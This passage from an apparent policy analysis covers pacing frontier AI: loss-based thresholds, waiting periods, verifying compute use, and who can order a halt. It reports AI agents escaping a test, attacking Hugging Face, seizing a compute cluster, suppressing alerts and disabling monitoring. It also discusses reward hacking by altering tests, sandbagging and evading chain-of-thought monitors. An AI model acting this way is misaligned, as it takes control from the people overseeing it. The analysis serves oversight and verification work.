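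According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI itself lists several drawbacks of the metric: chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, developers use different training and test data, perplexity doesn't map directly onto tasks, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per character. If one company's tokens average four characters and the other's five, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scoring per character would solve that problem, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen, and few would want to hand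 over their private code for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

thezvi wrote on 30 November that Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities directly, and complained that the company had named no concrete alternative. Five days later, draganover (2026) reported in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Anthropic had also released loss figures, and linked to research in which the company discusses the disadvantages of loss as a pacing measure. Tests of capability can catch gains from reinforcement learning and better tools, but they take longer, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A company could use both kinds of measure and impose the wait if either showed a clear gain.

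Loss also matters to the waiting period because a large fall in loss is a sign that existing monitors may be less effective, as well as a sign of greater ability. Draganover collects evidence that models with lower loss can reliably do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Loss is an incomplete guide, because changes to a model's architecture, such as looping its layers, can further increase the work it does without written reasoning.

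A company could also stay under a threshold by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 10% higher than their predecessor on a set of research tasks. A company that trains four models in a row, each 3% better than the last, ends up 12.6% ahead, and none of the four has to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring from the last model that completed a full waiting period, which would cover the fourth model. Anthropic's own rule has no stated minimum gain, so on a literal reading even a 3% improvement would trigger it.

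The rule also needs to specify carefully when the 14-day wait starts. If it starts only when training ends, a company could use a checkpoint from the last week of training for research, even though that checkpoint might be almost as capable as the finished model. If it starts when pretraining ends, the 14 days could run out during a month of reinforcement learning, before the final model exists. A firm rule would cover every checkpoint above the threshold and restart the wait after any training that raised the score substantially.

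Somebody also has to apply the definitions honestly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't see how to write the requirement so that a company couldn't game it. A company could also game a delay rule if its own report decides whether its model has to wait.

### Safety work as a way round

The exemption is reasonable because keeping a capable new model idle leaves the company less safe if the model can find security holes or help researchers understand how it behaves.

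But safety research often makes models more capable. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. Suppose a new model helps by rewriting a coding task that had rewarded cheating. The next model can no longer earn a reward by altering the tests, so it learns to write better code. The change makes that model both more honest and a better programmer, and classifying the project as safety or capabilities research cannot separate the two effects.

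A company could instead let the new model study itself, attack the company's defences and propose fixes, but keep its work out of the training recipe for the next model until the wait was over. Urgent security repairs could still go ahead, because they don't need to pass through the recipe. The restriction would delay some useful alignment work by two weeks under Anthropic's rule, or by two to three months under the proposed law. The longer delay would be a real loss if the next model was already in training.

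The exemption also gives a model access to internal systems when people know least about it. During safety work it may run code, read files and look for vulnerabilities, much as OpenAI's agents were doing when they broke out of their test in July. The waiting period does not reduce that risk. Protection against it depends on the company's judgement, made before the exempt work starts, that the model is safe to use internally.

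### What people can do with the time

A new model doesn't become easier to read with time, so a delay is useful only if people use it for work such as fitting classifiers to the new weights, planting known violations to see how many the monitors miss, and examining how the model behaves when it doesn't seem to suspect a test. METR and Redwood's investigation inside OpenAI took six days on site, so 14 days is enough for a focused inquiry. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a study that long would fit only into the longer period that Amodei wants written into law.

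The wait should not end automatically if the results are bad, and the proposed law would let an agency extend it. Pachocki would go further and replace the fixed wait with a condition. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example through a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he has in mind.

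A condition for ending the delay addresses unreadable computation more directly than a fixed number of days, but it is much harder to agree on. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A company under commercial pressure might also declare an inadequate monitor good enough. A rule could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum number of days for every covered model and listing tests it must pass before the wait ends.

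### Critics and supporters

Many critics question Amodei's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic and its associates would control the institutions that regulate everyone else, and quotes a parody of Amodei's essay in which he wants to slow competitors so that Anthropic stays ahead. A post that Freedom Bunker reproduces instead claims that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants its rivals to wait for it. These accusations don't affect whether a waiting period would work, but the concern about control is relevant to who should judge which models it covers.

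Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that regulation suited to companies with many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. This objection is not very convincing against the waiting period alone, since a small company that trains no frontier models would never have to wait. It applies better to the accompanying testing and auditing, which could be expensive for a newcomer approaching the frontier.

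In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. The 14-day rule is open to that objection, because Anthropic defines the frontier, decides what counts as safety work and can drop the rule whenever it likes. Amodei partly agrees. Thezvi quotes him as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is why Amodei wants legislation.

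Among supporters of limits, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus is less sure that it is exactly right for pacing, but thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone. Much of the acceleration, in Tenobrus's view, seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

The hardest objection to a delay is that some competitors might not wait. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. A law that made every American company wait 90 days would roughly preserve their order, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

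How much of the American companies' lead the wait would use up again depends on how far each model improves on the last. With 30 days to build a generation and a 90-day wait, about three generations fit in a year. If each wait sets the companies back nine days, they lose 27 days a year, and a six-month lead lasts more than six years. If each sets them back 45 days, they lose 135 days a year, and the lead is gone in about 16 months. The wait would therefore set them back most during rapid self-improvement, which is also when it would be most useful. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

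Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* earlier proposed that companies set their own speed limits, with an exception if keeping to the limit would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception might persuade more companies to accept a limit, but they could easily use it so often that the limit had little effect. For example, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September one of its managers reported seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A rival that wanted to end its wait early could cite either fact, though neither proves that Google is less cautious.

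## Limiting and counting computing power

A company is more likely to respect a waiting period if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that checking this means making sure that none of a company's machines is running the restricted model. That requires accounting for the machines, but not reading the model's reasoning.

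Latent computation leaves no text, but it still uses chips, electricity and slots in a job schedule. Large training runs also send a lot of data between machines. People can measure all of these without knowing what the computation is about. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, adds that only a few companies have computing power on the necessary scale, so measurements are needed in only a few places. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour.

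### Quotas, cut-offs and proof

To limit a job in advance, a company needs control of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. To stop the job while it runs, the company needs a command that reaches every running process. Proving to an outsider that the job stayed off is much harder, because the proof has to cover every machine the company might have used, including any it did not disclose.

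| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotas and credentials | A job can't exceed its allowance | Control of the scheduler | Available now |
| Records of chip use | Where the declared chip-hours went | Job logs and a count of all chips | Companies keep logs; outside audits are a proposal |
| Re-running samples | A declared job produced the recorded result | Code, data and weights | Prototypes of some parts |
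| Power and activity sensors | A chip is probably training a model | A probe or tamper-proof counters | Laboratory tests |
| Network caps | Separate machines can't train a large model together at a useful speed | Control of the links between machines | Four-chip prototype |
| Location checks | Where a chip is | The chip maker's software | In use |
| Chips that can't train efficiently | New hardware is of little use for training | Control of chip production | Proposal |
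| Inspection | Which machines are present and how they are connected | Entry to the building | Familiar from arms control; a proposal for AI |

Suppose an agent that tests training recipes has a quota of 10,000 chip-hours. It also has a credential, a digital key that admits its jobs to the cluster and expires after an hour. If the agent uses 500 chips at once, the quota runs out after 20 hours. If the manager on call doesn't renew the credential, whether by choice or because they missed the alarm, the work stops within the hour. This works only if the scheduler kills jobs when their credential expires. If it checks credentials only when a job starts, a long job will keep running.

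CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies already track computing use by project, so they have much of what they need to enforce quotas. As with any stopping mechanism, the agents must not be able to change the controls. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Agents that control a cluster may be able to raise their own quotas, so the scheduler and the keys should be kept on machines that no agent can administer.

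Economists disagree about how much a quota would slow research. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and Wu of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the study's analysis, research labour could replace computing power, so a company might make up for a quota by using more AI labour. In another version, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs, progress needed both labour and computing power, so a quota would slow research. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a quota that covers the agents as well as their experiments limits both.

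### Auditing a month of chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes compute accounting among its methods, to show that declared data centres have no large undeclared uses. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and service to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. One of his examples is a 10% cap on the share used for AI research.

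In a hypothetical audit, a company with 100,000 chips has promised to use no more than 10% of its computing power for AI research. Over 30 days, it has 72 million chip-hours available, so it may use up to 7.2 million for that research. The auditors subtract the chip-hours used by the jobs in the company's logs from the 72 million total.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Total available | 72.00 |
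| Serving customers | 52.00 |
| AI research | 7.00 |
| Safety research | 4.00 |
| Idle time and repairs | 6.84 |
| Unexplained | 2.16 |

The unexplained remainder is only 3% of the total, but it equals 3,000 chips working all month. If the company spent all of it on AI research, the research share was 12.7% and the company broke its promise. To confirm that the company kept its promise, the auditors would have to reduce the remainder to 0.2 million hours, which is less than 0.3% of the total.

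The auditors can be more confident that the company didn't train a large new model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips could have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the month's remainder. That is about 3% of the 10²⁶ operations above which a US order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report training runs (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A year of similar remainders could reach 37% of that threshold, so the auditors should add them up instead of starting afresh each month.

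The missing hours would easily cover smaller work. If each chip can serve four agents, those hours could keep 12,000 agents writing and testing code around the clock. They could also cover many updates that need little compute. The audit is therefore much better at ruling out a new frontier model than at ruling out the faster research cycle that leads to one.

The explained hours may also include undisclosed AI research. If the auditors can vouch for only 95% of the customer service, another 2.6 million hours become uncertain. Lifland warns that a company's publicly available model could do AI research whose results flow back into the company, or that a company could use a competitor's public model for the same purpose. There is also no standard for what counts as "research". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing power a project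 uses, which would include its failed experiments.

### Re-running samples of the work

A log entry records only what the company claims a job was, but auditors can check the claim by repeating part of the job. During a training run, for example, the company could save a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and immediately give the auditors its hash, a fingerprint of the file that doesn't reveal the contents. Later, the auditors could pick a checkpoint at random, train from it with the declared data and code, and see whether they get the next checkpoint.

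If the company has falsified ten of a run's 200 stretches, checking 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one and takes a tenth as much computing as the original run. A match proves that the declared procedure produced that checkpoint, even when nobody can interpret the weights, but it proves nothing about jobs the company left out of the log.

Auditors also cannot repeat the work without the company's most valuable secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, 2026) proposes keeping those secrets on the company's own site. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of machines. Only the hashes go to the verifier, who can later challenge any of them. The company must then put the matching data into an isolated room on its site, where computers belonging to each side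 repeat the work and release a result only if they agree.

Cankaya argues that random checks needn't catch every violation. A company that wants to cheat in secret fails if the verifier catches it once, so the checks deter it when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. But a mismatch found in a check can also come from a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Chips can also get slightly different results from the same calculation if they add the numbers in a different order. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, or a real violation could pass as a malfunction.

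Developers have built prototype network taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the monitored site. Traffic inside the data centre is harder to tap because there is far more of it.

Cryptography may eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, which produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs took about 72 to 94 times as much GPU work as serving the model normally. If a company proved one randomly chosen reply in 1,000, it would add roughly 7% to 9%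 to the GPU work of serving the model. The proof would help show that a company was serving an approved model and not the one that was supposed to wait. It doesn't cover training, and it can't show that the company's other machines were idle.

### Watching chips and cables

Training also leaves physical traces. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Five-second recordings were enough to distinguish training, inference and unrelated computing with 97% accuracy. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

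Rahman and Tajdari used the activity counters built into nine models of Nvidia chip, which record measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs it hadn't seen before. A chip's owner could also falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering.

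In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of the operator's declared work, rather than the pattern of training, and raises an alarm at anything that doesn't match. It caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among ordinary service, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

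That is fast enough to trigger an automatic halt, but the test used one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, they would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Watching a whole data centre's electricity supply would require fewer sensors, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this on synthetic data because real measurements weren't available.

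A cap on network speed limits training directly. When many machines train one model, they must exchange corrections to its weights after each step, whereas machines that answer users hardly need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 1 gigabyte per second between two machines during training and about 10 kilobytes per second while answering users.

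They also made rough estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Training it would mean exchanging about 1.34 terabytes of corrections at a time, perhaps every ten seconds. A 72-chip machine serving the model to users would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second. A cap of 10 megabytes per second would therefore leave plenty of room for serving users, but would stretch a single exchange to about 37 hours. The cap would be much weaker against small updates. For an add-on with 0.32% as many numbers to train, an exchange would take only seven minutes.

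Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still stood out clearly from service traffic. They warn that better methods might keep traffic under a cap. Their prototype ran entirely in software on machines that the monitored company would control, so the company could easily falsify the measurements.

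### Location checks, special chips and inspectors

None of these methods helps if the verifier doesn't know where the chips are. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can report the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to install it, and also plans physical checks. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Location tracking makes smuggled chips easier to find, but it doesn't show what they compute.

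*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips with an extra processor that issues a verifiable receipt for what data they process and how. One unsolved problem is how to count the computing power used to produce the training data. If another model used a million chip-hours to write the training examples, for instance, the receipt might show the examples but not the chip-hours. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan that goes further, with chips that the American or Chinese government could halt at any time.

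In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of new AI models by changing which chips are made. Manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make ones that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the pause might last ten years. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the group, governments could enforce it because one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Inspectors would still have to monitor the old chips until they were out of use.

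Inspectors can count machines, follow cables and look for chips missing from the company's list. Cankaya's system would need constant monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch. The companies and governments that own the buildings may resist, because inspections thorough enough to be conclusive could also expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

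### When training looks like ordinary service

Nearly all the sensors and caps rely on distinguishing training from inference. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because the model uses inference to generate its attempts at training tasks. Suppose a company uses 950 chips to generate attempts at coding tasks and 50 to update the model. A perfect classifier would label 95% of the chips "inference", although all 1,000 are being used to train the next model.

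Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a network cap may not work against reinforcement learning for this reason, and they leave a full analysis to later work. Kimpson's test has a related limit, because he counted a five-second window as training only if it contained a complete update. A sensor of this kind might recognise the 50 chips, but the other 950 could look much like chips serving customers.

To tell customer service from training, an auditor has to find out where the output goes. The work is service if the output goes to customers, and part of a training run if it goes to a scoring program that sends its scores to a training program. Network taps and sampled re-runs could show this, but they require much more access than a power meter. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that rules based on training compute may stop working as companies shift computing power to inference. Outsiders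 will find it especially hard to see when a company feeds inference results back into training.

Some researchers would avoid the problem by banning all training for a time. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that a verifier would then only have to check that the monitored chips run permitted models. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue. Lui cautions against putting all or most of the effort into verifying a full ban. Even if that verification worked perfectly, permitted models could still write better training code during the pause. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang", which could cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes.

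### Cheaper methods and undeclared chips

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, the monthly remainder in the invented audit, initially enough for 3% of a large training run, would be enough for 6% after one year and about 25% after three. The authority setting the limit would have to keep lowering it, and would need to know about efficiency gains that companies keep secret. Supporters of inference-only chips accept that the length of their pause would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

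Copies of a model outside the declared data centres are a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps that would cover all the traffic of a declared site, but it leaves undeclared computing resources out of scope. A verifier would have to look for those using other evidence, such as chip sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

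Such a search is more likely to find a secret training run than a stolen model that is already running. Mint estimates that going significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a frontier one. In the FlashProve tests, eight chips were enough to serve Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A research model of that size, copied to a rented server, could continue working after every declared data centre had shut down.

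### No test for self-improvement yet

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues found no method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold. Work published since then has made it easier to check what chips are doing, but has not produced one. A loop could stay within its chip-hour limit, run only declared jobs and use an approved model, and still find a much better way to train the next model.

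An outsider could combine a limit on chip-hours with regular tests of what the company's agents can do. The limit would cap the amount of research, and the tests might reveal a jump in the research's productivity. But the outsider would have to choose a threshold and trust that the agents weren't deliberately underperforming on the tests. The firms that build verification tools don't know what to test for first, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks companies and governments which claims they most need to check.

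*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that, with serious effort, it could become possible within a few years to verify rules on AI development in data centres. One scheme it described would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility verified by both sides. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* on 1 December 2026 that the tools were still not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off.

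## Who can order a halt

Measurements of chips and electricity can help stop AI development only if someone acts on them. In 2026, the orders that halted training or held models back came from inside the companies. Outsiders see less than the companies do, work more slowly, and mostly have no power to give such orders.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can stop today | Time to act | If the company ignores it |
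| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer on duty | Alarms, logs and running jobs | Agents, experiments and training runs | Seconds to hours | She can go to the board or a regulator |
| Leadership and board | What staff report to them | Anything the company runs | Hours to weeks | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Embedded evaluator | What its agreement allows | Nothing | Weeks to months | It can publish, within limits |
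| Regulator or court | Filings, incident reports, subpoenaed documents | Mainly releases; a court order could cover testing | Months | Fines or contempt of court |
| International body | Nothing, since none has the authority | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |

### The engineer on duty

The engineer on duty is by far the fastest of these. With a system like OpenAI's Control Room, she can cut off a research job's output in under a minute. But she usually has no say over whether a finished model is used in the research or how many chips a project gets.

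She also depends on alarms that agents may be able to silence. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in November that the risk grows once a model enters internal use, because staff can then give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

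An engineer might also hesitate to halt a run because she fears for her job. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. Similar worries might lead an engineer to ask a manager before stopping an expensive run, which would add to the halt delay.

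Even an engineer who has time and support may not order a halt. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, fears that people who approve each step will lose track of what is happening and let the process continue because of the AI's arguments that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, an engineer will find it even harder to overrule a system that has more expertise in training models than she does. A rule that makes pausing the default, like OpenAI's for severe alerts, helps her because she can stop the job without first winning an argument.

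### Leadership and the board

A company's leaders can order a halt at every stop point inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders' weakness is that they get their information second-hand. During the July outage, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, although some of their staff did.

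In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal use, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use. The framework doesn't say that development must stop when the risk is too high.

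OpenAI's framework treats poor monitorability as a danger in itself. It sets three tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. A company could use this as a trigger for a halt. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory and separate from the risks of self-improvement, and it decides whether a model has reached one by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

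The framework's schedule is also slow compared with the improvement loop. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, though a serious incident or a large change in a model may prompt an earlier update. If a company finished a new model every two months, three would arrive between scheduled reviews. The Preparedness Framework was under revision by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

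Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two companies with such a rule are a month apart, neither has to stop, however worrying the evidence. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

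Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run. The change matters more to people outside leadership, because an employee or board member who wants a halt can no longer cite a promise that applies regardless of what competitors do.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic started first. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

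OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

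| Evaluator | What it may inspect | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems for assessing risk | Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
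| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, alignment tests and safety case documents | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computation during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

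None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a job. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, while nobody has to act on a report METR writes.

Evaluators therefore apply pressure mainly by publishing. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms allow only a few kinds of redaction, but outsiders can't check much of METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration.

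The limits at OpenAI matter more for the improvement loop. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can report publicly only on released ones. An unreleased model that does research all day is the kind whose faults could reach its successor, and Transluce could not report those faults publicly. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise concerns directly with it. Of the bodies that any of the four evaluators can reach, that committee probably comes closest to having the power to order a halt.

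Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

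Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual evaluators and often chooses whom they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It is reasonable to screen outsiders for security and conflicts of interest when they will handle unreleased models, but control over whom they interview is harder to defend. An evaluator who met only OpenAI's leaders in July, for instance, would not have heard about the message board.

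OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. As a start, Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. If a company refuses to show an evaluator the logs of a particular model, the refusal is evidence that a board or a regulator can use.

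Money and time also limit the evaluators. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and computing credits. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. Goodfire is a less obvious choice as an independent judge, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. All these projects take longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait. Unless evaluators share early results, their findings about a new model will arrive after that model has started work on the next one.

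### What the law reaches

A regulator's order to halt would carry more weight than a report. But the laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish and report information, and they apply most clearly to models that a company sells or offers to the public.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Reach into training and internal research use | Power to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force for the largest general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Partial: providers must assess risks that stem from development, but the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
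| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Partial: large developers must plan for catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure of safety procedures and serious incidents | None over training |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 | Disclosure of safety procedures and serious incidents | None over training |
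| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Companies may apply it to internal work | None |

The law covers some internal use of AI models, but it doesn't give any official a clear power to suspend a training run or stop a company from using a new model for research. The European Commission comes closest. If a company already sells a model in the EU, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a serious risk and can remove the model from the market. It would be much harder for the Commission to act against a successor that the company keeps inside its American offices.

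California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is the law that deals most directly with the improvement loop. It mentions the possibility that a model used internally will evade oversight. OpenAI treats its governance framework as its compliance document for this law and the EU's code of practice, so the framework's narrow coverage of internal use shows how a leading company interprets its duties under them.

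A company covered by the California law normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the 15-day deadline, if an incident occurred on the first day of Anthropic's waiting period, the state might not learn of it until a day after the wait had ended. The law does protect certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, so an engineer whose managers ignored her could take her warning to the authorities.

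In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because nobody yet knew which risks would materialise or how to test for them. He argued that rules written too early would have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

The White House accord could cover more of what happens inside the companies than these laws do, because its scope depends on what each company agrees to show. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments, which cover training and internal use, as part of its commitments under the accord. But a company that broke its pledge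 would not be breaking the law.

### A court order instead

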